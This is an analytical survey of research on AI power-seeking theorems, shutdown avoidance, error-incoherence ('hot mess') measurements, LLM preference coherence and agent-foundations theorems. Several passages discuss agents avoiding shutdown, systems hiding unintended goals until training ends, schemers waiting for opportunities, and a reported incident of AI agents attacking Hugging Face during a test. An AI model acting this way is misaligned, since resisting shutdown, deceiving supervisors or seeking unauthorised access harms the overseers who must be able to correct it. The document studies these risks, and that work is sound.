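*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the objection that training shapes an agent's goals. It considers only goals that would make the agent's behaviour during training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit the training perfectly. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

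Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has learned a goal that makes shutting down the best action. In their model, shutdown pays its reward only once.
2. Take some other new state that the agent could keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, those visits together count for more than one visit. Shutdown must therefore have the higher reward, or the agent would have gone to the other state.
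3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher one again and again, so it avoids shutdown.
4. The agent saw neither state during training, so the swapped goal fits the training just as well.

If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that don't, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three states this is three quarters again, and with 99 it is 99%. The agent may not need to be very patient. If it can reach a state one step later than shutdown and stay there, γ only has to be above a half.

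The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the agent learns one of these goals at random, with every goal equally likely. This makes the rewards in new states unrelated to anything the agent learned. In new levels, the CoinRun agent ran to the end, which was coherent and closely related to its training, although it wasn't what the designers wanted. An agent with random rewards for unfamiliar states would have no particular reason to do that. The theorem is right that training data are consistent with many goals, but choosing among them at random doesn't reflect how networks actually generalise.

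Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions and would like later work to relax them. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The sign of the rewards matters because if every state except shutdown had a negative reward, the agent would do best to shut down at once.

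*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, describes how training could reinforce power-seeking goals. Suppose a capable system already has broad goals that its developers didn't intend. It will behave well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour earns high rewards, which reinforce the unintended goals behind it. When the system notices that training is over, it starts to seek power more openly. This mechanism would make power-seeking goals more likely than if goals were drawn at random, but it requires a system that already has such goals and understands its situation well enough to hide them. Researchers can look for such goals and understanding in particular systems, whereas no experiment could check a count of all possible goals.

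### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad's broadest complaint is that these theorems address the wrong conclusion. A result about shutdown would help explain why people couldn't just turn off an AI system that was trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system would try to do so. As Turner and colleagues define power, an agent gains it whenever it becomes better placed to achieve a range of goals, whether it wants to save the whales or rule the world.

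The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may have some bias towards preserving their options. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep an option available is also weaker than a drive to make it as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that showing AI agents will seek power in a worrying sense requires more substantial assumptions about what they want.

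Thorstad doubts that future systems will have the crude goals that many warnings depend on. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise the problem with such a plan, but weaker evidence about what it would do as an agent with a task to finish.

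In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported on an incident in which AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Such a report can show that trained agents sometimes seek unauthorised access as a means to another end. It can't show how common such motives are, or that the agents wanted power for anything beyond their immediate task.

### Power in a decision tree

Tarsney agrees with much of this criticism but thinks the thesis contains some truth, which he tries to state without assuming discounted rewards or a particular kind of environment. In his model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three outcomes. At any point, its possible strategies give it access to a set of lotteries over those outcomes, and it has more power when that set is larger.

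The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random in a carefully limited sense. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must not make a function any more or less likely, every region of possible utility functions must have some chance, and the agent must almost certainly care which outcome it gets. Beyond that, Tarsney assumes nothing about the distribution. He then compares four meanings of "a larger set":

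| Position A has more power than position B if... | A random agent that has to choose between them... |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | is more likely to choose A |
| A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers more than B once some outcomes swap labels | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction once some outcomes swap labels | is more likely to choose A |

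These results cover several of the standard examples. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which would usually give it the same lottery over outcomes as being destroyed, so survival rarely removes any of its options. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. General resources such as money come closest to helping with every goal, and an agent will accept a sufficiently small risk to gain this kind of power. Tarsney admits that real choices are rarely this simple, since nearly every option closes off others.

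He also proves that nobody can extend the idea to a complete ranking. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, it works like this:

- **Veto:** the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/3.
- **Boost:** the agent raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/6.

| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
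|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent picks the veto to avoid its one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent picks the boost, regardless of which outcome is the bad or the good one. A population made up almost entirely of either type can therefore meet all of Tarsney's conditions. If the veto were ranked as giving more power than the boost, the hard-to-please population would usually choose the option with less power, and under the opposite ranking the easy-to-please population would. If the four utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each kind of control is better exactly half the time.

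More computing power would not help with this problem, because these agents are already perfect maximisers facing a fully known tree. We still can't say which option gives more power until we know something about their goals.

### Close to absolute power

Every such agent ranks absolute power at least as high as any other position, because an agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, including its favourite. Nobody will ever have quite that much power, but expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so a position very close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

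Even then, whether an agent should try to seize power depends heavily on what it already has. Suppose success would bring its favourite outcome, worth 1, failure would leave it with 0, and doing nothing would give it 0.5. It should make the attempt if the chance of success is above 50%. If doing nothing were worth 0.95, the chance would have to be above 95%. If doing nothing were worth 0.5 but success brought only a somewhat better position, worth 0.6, the chance would have to be above 83%. The last case is closer to the present world, where even the most powerful people have many rivals and seeking power is risky. Tarsney expects the thesis to be relatively uninformative about how AI agents would behave in such a world.

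He adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But his results don't establish that figure for any real system, because he doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI agents will be close to random.

More power for one agent does not always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and peppers, but would each go along with whatever anyone else suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the others. When agents want different things and won't give way, they must compete for power, at least to some extent. The argument for catastrophe depends on this competition making it useful, for most goals, to disempower others, but neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues have worked out when it does.

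## Whether more capable AI systems behave more like ideal agents

Yudkowsky and other defenders of coherence arguments expect AI systems to behave more like expected utility maximisers as they become more capable. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so that a single goal explains less of what they do. Researchers have since looked for both trends in language models and appear to have found both.

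Sohl-Dickstein's own evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed a total of 60 entities: AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and institutions. Without knowing the hypothesis, five others ranked the whole list by intelligence and another six ranked it by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to one group tended to seem less coherent to the other. This is evidence about people's impressions, and the coherence question asked both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. These can differ, since a large company, for example, may pursue a hundred different aims and still be good at all of them.

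### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used measurements instead of impressions. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into bias, which is the error in its average answer, and variance, which is how widely its answers scatter around that average.

```
error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = (variance, summed over all questions)
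                    / (error, summed over all questions)
```

Error-incoherence runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions many times, and both are right 60% of the time. The table uses the Brier score, the sum of squared errors used earlier to measure Joshua's inaccuracy about the coin.

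| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 60 questions, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 60% of the time on every question, with its mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong answers | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |

Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer could give much better results with the scattered model, but it wouldn't help with the steady one. Hägele and colleagues suggest that steady failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while scattered failures look more like industrial accidents.

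They used five kinds of task, each with a definite target, because bias has no meaning without one.

| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers multiple-choice questions in advanced science | The correct option |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions of general knowledge | The correct option |
| SWE-bench | Repairs real faults in software, working step by step with tools | Passing every test of the repaired code |
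| Safety questions | Says, for instance, whether it would accept being disconnected | The answer labelled as safe |
| Synthetic optimiser | Copies an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function | The lowest point |

The language models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, in several sizes up to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the team used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers for each set. When they drew 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the overall estimates stabilised after around 30 answers, though estimates for single questions did not necessarily do so. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly report a version of the measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another way to compare sets of probabilities, and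 found the same pattern with the Brier score.

### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The clearest finding was that, on all these tasks, variance accounted for a larger share of models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, this relationship was nearly identical for models of every size, although the larger ones got more questions right. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

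Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of a model's attempts at each GPQA question with the shorter half. They did the same for SWE-bench, measuring length by the number of actions. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for this comparison. On a multiple-choice question, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. This explanation fits the multiple-choice results better than those from SWE-bench, where the model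 writes code. Even if the explanation is right, the correlation still holds, which is enough to predict how errors will look on long tasks of the same kind.

Deliberately giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4. The team suspects that a larger budget helps models go back and correct themselves. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. For the scattered model in the table above, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.59 to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 73% to 22%. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an e-mail.

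### Larger models

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence also fell on the easiest questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend the team describes as noisy.

A model can improve and still become more incoherent in this sense if its bias shrinks faster than its variance. Suppose squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while variance falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Total error drops from 0.8 to 0.5, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 60%. Roughly the same thing happened on the hardest questions, where squared bias fell about as steeply as on other questions but variance fell much more slowly. Error-incoherence also rose on the hardest MMLU questions for the Gemma3 family, but not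 for the Llama3 family.

In the synthetic task, bias also fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. The networks were tiny, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and they chose their steps deterministically. The variance was therefore the spread across 4,096 starting points, not inconsistency between repeated attempts at one problem.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argued that the original abstract reported these results selectively, since in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In Gemma3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. A member of Hägele's team replied below the post that error-incoherence rises robustly with intelligence in two of their three settings. This is true, but those two are the survey and the synthetic task. The third setting,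 where results were mixed, is the only one that measures actual language models. The team has since revised its summary of the research and now calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

This still counts against the view that greater size alone makes behaviour more consistent. It is weak evidence for the hot mess hypothesis, which predicts that behaviour becomes less consistent.

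### From scattered errors to safety

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. One problem with this inference is that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how much error the model makes. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that it would be extremely good at its task. The team member replied that this would still be a better position to be in, because if such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, the goal would change from run to run.

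That reply does not seem to follow from the measure. Suppose a model answers correctly in 90% of runs and commits the same act of sabotage in the other 10%. By the Brier score, its squared bias is 0.02 and its variance is 0.18, so its error-incoherence is 90%. In general, a model that makes only one kind of mistake, with probability *p*, has an error-incoherence of 1 − *p*. Rare mistakes therefore look incoherent even when they all serve the same end. The team member also said that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that its developers didn't want. This is true of a schemer that acts every time, but one that waits for a good opportunity would show up mostly as variance if what it regards as an opportunity differs between runs.

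An agent with a stable goal can also make random errors. The delivery robot falls on some trips and not on others, but it is trying to reach the mail room on every trip. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* lists several ways an AI agent with good aims can fail. The agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or fail to look for a danger that one question would have revealed. The post predicts that lost instructions account for most of the incoherence on long tasks, but it reports no data. It suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. If the prediction is right, the measurements reflect memory more than goals, and better memory could remove much of the incoherence.

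Calculating bias also requires a known target, so nobody can do it for a system whose real goal is hidden, or for one doing an open-ended job with no correct answer. Even an official target can be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that reliably repairs the fault but fails a bad test will seem reliably wrong, so such flaws would make error-incoherence look lower than it is.

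The team also argues that among all the ways a complex system could develop over time, almost none amount to optimising a fixed goal. RobertM quoted a rebuttal written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, which said that almost none amount to writing grammatical English either, yet language models do that well because developers trained them to. The team member agreed and said the point was that developers have to work for every useful property. But RobertM had also pointed out that AI companies are working hard on this particular property, since they want systems that reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods. A commenter called the premise ridiculous, given that the companies compete on METR's measure of how long a task their models can complete. The team member replied to RobertM that companies are trying to reduce errors overall, but are doing little to change whether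 the remaining errors are consistent.

The two sides agreed on one criticism, that the term "coherence" had confused readers. The team member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The team still expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in loss have often carried over from toy systems to large ones. However, the trend with model size differs between model families and between easy and hard questions, so it is unclear which trend to extrapolate. The experiments also date from the summer of 2025, and developers have since released far more capable models.

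### Five hundred outcomes in order

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from asking models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as answers. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

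They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the choices varied, this utility was a bell curve with an average and a spread, and the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability:

```
P(x over y) = Φ( (average of x − average of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y) )
```

Φ turns a distance into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, both with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84% of the time. When the fitted utilities predict choices that were not used to fit them, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking.

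More capable models gave more decisive answers, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices. *Revealed Rationality*, a survey of such work by the economist Andrews (2026), reports that the larger models also largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility.

Defenders of coherence arguments predicted this, at least for transitivity. The evidence on completeness is weaker. A model that can only answer "A" or "B" cannot show that it finds two outcomes incomparable, and a decisive answer could reflect either a preference or just a habit. Adding a small bonus to one option, as Thornley did with the egg, would be a better test for a gap in its preferences. Averaging over both orders also hides some inconsistency. A model that always picked whichever outcome came first would pick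 each outcome equally often, so it would look indifferent instead of erratic.

Changes of wording can considerably change some models' choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports how 30 models chose between a short-term and a long-term option. Relabelling the options from a and b to x and y made almost no difference to most models at some time horizons, but several families became less stable at others. Describing the same choice in eight different settings, such as one with the model as the head of a household, shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses similar changes, such as redescribing how many people a treatment saves, to compare the principles that models state with the choices they make.

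Sensitivity to setting isn't always a fault, since a head of a household may have good reasons to be more patient than a gambler. But if a ranking changes with the setting, an experimenter who has measured it in one setting can't assume it holds in another.

### Tests without an answer key

Andrews proposes to test models with theorems by which an agent's choices pass a test if and only if some utility function or set of probabilities fits them all. Many classical axioms cover every choice an agent could make, so Andrews uses versions that apply to a limited set of answers. The test doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it only compares the model's answers with each other.

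For probabilities, the score is the largest loss per dollar at stake that a Dutch book can guarantee. Joshua's score was 0.30 at the start, and any coherent agent scores 0.

To test a model's preferences, researchers can give it a budget to spend at different prices. Suppose it has 10 coins, apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. It could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for 8 coins, so it seems to prefer the first basket. The prices are then swapped, and it spends 10 coins on 4 apples and 2 loaves, although the first basket now costs only 8. These choices contradict each other for any shopper who would rather have more than less. Economists measure the contradiction with an efficiency index, the largest fraction of the budget at which it disappears. The index is 0.8 in this example and 1 for a consistent shopper.

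The test rules out some behaviour only because it assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, a shopper that was indifferent between all baskets would pass whatever it bought. This is a version of Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function. Another test, from the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, uses bets to check whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could together explain every choice.

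The results that Andrews collects do not all agree:

- In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 shopping problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average efficiency was above 0.997 in each, better than people in comparable experiments, though there were only two goods and few budgets.
- Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent.
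- Tak and colleagues tested the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 2026 and found widespread violations, with far fewer in models that used more reasoning.
- Paleka and colleagues found in 2025 that models' forecasts of related events often contradicted each other, even after long reasoning. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

The most relevant result for the selection argument is from 2025, when Chandak and colleagues trained models to forecast real events. The training rewarded accuracy and did not directly reward consistency, but the models' forecasts also became more consistent. This is the mechanism that defenders of coherence arguments describe. However, contradictions directly lowered the score in this case, so Bales would also expect consistency to improve, and the result concerns beliefs rather than preferences.

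Andrews also suggests using the tests in training to penalise models for inconsistent answers. If developers do this, consistent choices in later models will be poor evidence that capability alone produces consistency. He stresses that passing the tests would not make a model safe, since a perfectly consistent agent can have terrible goals.

### Offering models what they prefer

A consistent ranking might also have no influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice experiment on seven newer models, with outcomes such as policies and numbers of lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

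The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. For each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who did not see the promise, compared the results. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons in the same way to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice the difference.

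| Difference between the prompts | How often the judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or one the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs, offering models what they preferred made no detectable difference to their performance. It produced no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas appealing to the models to try hard produced a reliable improvement in 25 of them.

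The models did worse work when the sponsor promised something harmful, so the promise had some effect on them even if they had no reason to believe in the sponsor. That effect may be a separate habit learned in safety training, since Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The experiment tests only whether preferences affect effort. Zhou and Ackerman mention work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An expected utility maximiser that cared about the promised outcomes and believed the offer would have worked harder for the ones it preferred, as long as it also preferred to spare effort.

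### How the findings could all be true

Choosing between two outcomes takes one step, while repairing software can take a hundred. Suppose a model has a stable ranking and a stable aim, but slips at random on 1% of its steps. It will make 99% of single choices correctly but complete a 100-step task without a slip only 37% of the time. Its failures will differ between attempts because the slips come at different points. A better model that slips half as often will choose more consistently and complete 61% of the long tasks, but its remaining failures will vary just as much. Mazeika and colleagues would report that coherence had grown, while Hägele and colleagues would report that error-incoherence had not fallen.

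The methods also treat randomness differently. Fitting a utility to many repeated choices averages out much of the noise, as averaging answers did for o4-mini, while error-incoherence measures the noise. Neither method shows whether the ranking guides what the model does over a long task. A model could learn from its training text to rank outcomes consistently when asked, and separately learn to write a good essay on request. Such a model would be more capable than its predecessors and still resemble the patchwork that Ngo described in 2018.

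Bias could also come to outweigh variance. Hägele and colleagues expect that if developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, greater capability will remove the variance and leave the consistent error that the objective causes. Suppose a system has a variance of 0.3 and a squared bias of 0.1, so its error-incoherence (variance as a share of total error) is 75%. If further training cuts the variance to 0.01, but the squared bias only falls to 0.05 because the objective is wrong, error-incoherence drops to 17%. The system would then make far fewer errors, and most of them would come from consistently pursuing the wrong objective.

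## Whether theories of agency can be tested on existing systems

The researchers who measured error-incoherence and models' preferences assumed that we can learn something about agents in general from studying today's AI systems. Alex Altair, who works in agent foundations, the search for a mathematical theory of agency, does not share this assumption. In the 2025 essay under which Ngo announced his change of mind, he says he finds it hard even to think how an experiment would be relevant to his work.

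### Mathematics about something real

Altair wants to understand agency as something that exists, whereas a mathematician can study any set of axioms, whether or not they describe anything. His methods are still almost entirely mathematical, because he thinks agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. He adds that the very powerful agents he worries about did not exist when he wrote and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. He thought the AI models of the time did not show the phenomenon he wanted to explain.

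Altair's example is the theory of computation. He thinks Archimedes could not have worked it out, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. People in Babbage's time had that idea, and Altair believes they could have developed the theory without inventing the transistor. He doubts that Turing needed any experiments for his 1936 paper, and he notes that researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. He thinks theorists today have similarly rich experience of agents.

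He also contrasts AI with chemistry. Chemists needed a lot of data to discover the laws of matter, whereas we already know the laws that AI systems follow, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but don't understand the phenomena they will produce. However, knowing the laws does not always make data unnecessary. Meteorologists, for example, know the equations for moving air but still need weather stations. One of Altair's own examples is the question of what fraction of AI systems will undergo instrumental convergence, and we could not answer that from the power-seeking theorems without knowing which goals training produces.

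### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

One critic replied that Altair's examples suffer from a selection effect, because people remember the elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger number that did not. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat theory. The field has yet to show that agency will have one too, so this cannot be taken for granted.

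A defender of theory answered with a list of basic ideas that came from thinking rather than experiment, including Einstein's on simultaneity, Turing's machines and information theory. The defender added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a method that rarely succeeds can be worthwhile if its successes are valuable enough. The critic replied that these theories became accepted because scientists later tested them and discarded the versions that failed. Neither side counted the failures, so neither could say how often this kind of theorising works.

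Computation is still Altair's best example, since nobody had to run an experiment to show that Turing's theorems were true. But theorists of computation had a sign that they had found the right concept, because the quite different definitions that Turing, Church and others gave in the 1930s turned out to be equivalent. Theorists of agency have no sign as clear, and Altair himself says they are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

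The critic also objected that there are already systems to test theories of agency on. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and current AI models are cheap to run experiments on. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first very powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy. Another critic listed questions theorists could already ask, such as whether ChatGPT uses anything like logical induction. This critic observed that the mathematics dates largely from around 2014 and that language models have been widely available since 2022, yet few people have tried to connect the two.

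### Is it like string theory?

Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics whose distinctive effects mostly appear at energies no experiment can reach. On this view, theorists of agency have also chosen a subject that nobody can examine, ideal superintelligence, and use humans and existing AI only as examples for their models to fit. Early computer scientists, by contrast, could expect to have computers one day.

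Altair replied that this misdescribed his work. He said he was trying to explain agency in general, and wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He had already written in the essay that his beliefs about how the ideas might eventually apply to reality guide his choice of mathematics. This answers the comparison with string theory, because anyone can buy access to an AI agent, whereas physicists cannot reach the energies string theory describes. It also makes his position on experiments harder to defend, because if a theory is supposed to predict what current systems do, experiments on those systems could show that it is wrong.

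### "More empirical grounding"

One writer argued in 2026 that asking for more empirical grounding in agent foundations is an incoherent compromise. In this writer's view, if future textbooks contain a self-contained body of concepts and proofs about agency, the field needs no experiments, just as building computers does not improve the theory of computation. If they don't, the writer argues, the field was confused, and researchers should work on whatever real problems remain once the confusion has gone.

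The two possibilities may cover every case, but nobody yet knows which is true. That is a reason to test, just as a doctor tests a patient who may or may not have an infection. Evidence from people and AI systems could help theorists decide whether agency is one thing and which definition to use. The writer accepts that experiments could identify which parts of the theory are worth pursuing, but considers that work outside the field. The remaining disagreement is about where the field's boundary lies, which matters little to someone deciding what to do next.

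An experiment cannot refute a valid theorem, but it can show that the theorem's assumptions are false of a particular system, or that its conclusion holds even when the assumptions are false.

The claim that there is nothing to test is also weaker now than it was in 2025. AI agents carry out long tasks with tools, and those that attacked Hugging Face behaved as the theory of instrumental convergence describes, even if they were less powerful than the ones Altair has in mind. His point about danger is somewhat weaker too, because companies have built such agents anyway, and researchers can study them whether or not the information would have justified building them.

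Experiments on today's agents can't establish what much more capable ones will do. One defender of theory pointed out that AI systems may invent new kinds of AI, which could have little in common with present models. Others expect current systems to influence later ones, so they think studying current systems gives useful but incomplete information.

### What a capable agent must know

Some recent theorems start from how well an agent performs, which researchers can measure. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof assumes only that, for every goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to an ideal agent. The agent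 doesn't need to have consistent preferences or always find the best policy.

Here, a world model is a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. An observer can recover these estimates just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose the delivery robot has a 20% chance of falling on the short route and can get up again.

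1. The observer gives the robot a choice of two ways to succeed. It can take the short route 100 times and fall at most *r* times, or take it 100 times and fall more than *r* times. Each option begins with a different action, so the observer can see which one the robot has chosen.
2. The observer repeats the offer for different values of *r*.
3. When *r* is 5, a capable robot aims for more than 5 falls, since that is very likely. When *r* is 40, it aims for at most 40.
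4. An ideal robot switches when *r* reaches about 20, the median number of falls. The observer divides this by 100 and gets 0.2.

A less capable robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. The theorem limits the error:

```
| estimate of P − P |  ≤  √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For a true probability of 0.2, this gives the following limits:

| Most steps in a goal, *n* | Error if the agent does at least 90% as well as an ideal one | Error if it does at least 10% as well |
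|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.189 | 0.566 |
| 101 | 0.060 | 0.179 |
| 1,001 | 0.019 | 0.057 |

An agent that usually fails at very long tasks can need as accurate a model as one that usually succeeds at shorter tasks. But a capable agent might still know almost nothing about rare events, such as disasters. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, an agent that does 90% as well as an ideal one on goals of up to 101 steps could misestimate that chance by nearly 0.005, about five times the true probability.

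This theorem avoids the problem that Shah raised for coherence arguments. A robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, but it would fail at nearly all the goals in this test. Savage's theorem also assigns beliefs to an agent, but they need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

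The theorem assumes an idealised environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the whole state. Every state must also be reachable from every other. This rules out a fall that destroys a robot, and the inescapable shutdown state in many models of power-seeking. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to settings with more randomness. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) develops related theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

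The conclusion is also weaker than the phrase "world model" may suggest. The probabilities can be worked out from the agent's policy, but this doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would count as containing a world model.

### Short-sighted agents and single goals

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. To reach a state immediately, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not the probability that it will. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy gives no useful limits on these probabilities, even if the agent is perfect.

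An agent with a single long-term goal also needs much less knowledge. Altair, Alfred Harwood and Jose Faustino published a theorem about this in 2026. Suppose an observer knows nothing about an environment with *s* states and *m* actions, and then learns the optimal policy for a single goal, expressed as rewards for particular states. The observer gains *s* × log₂ *m* bits of information. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. The knowledge that Richens and colleagues extract comes from the agent's ability to handle many goals.

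They tested their method in a randomly generated environment of this size. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and repeated each experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. But the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the length of goal the agent could handle with a low average failure rate.

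This is useful evidence because it shows that the conclusion can hold when the agent breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't show whether the method would work on a language model acting in the real world, where nobody can list the states.

### Fever and infection

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to handle changes in its environment must have learned what causes what.

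Suppose half the patients in a hospital have an infection. Fever occurs in 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others, so only 10% of patients without a fever are infected. An AI system isolates anyone with more than a 30% chance of infection. The hospital then uses the system on a ward where every patient has taken a drug that removes fever without affecting the infection. Half of these patients are infected, so the system should isolate them all. If it had learned only that fever and infection go together, or had wrongly learned that fever causes infection, it would isolate nobody.

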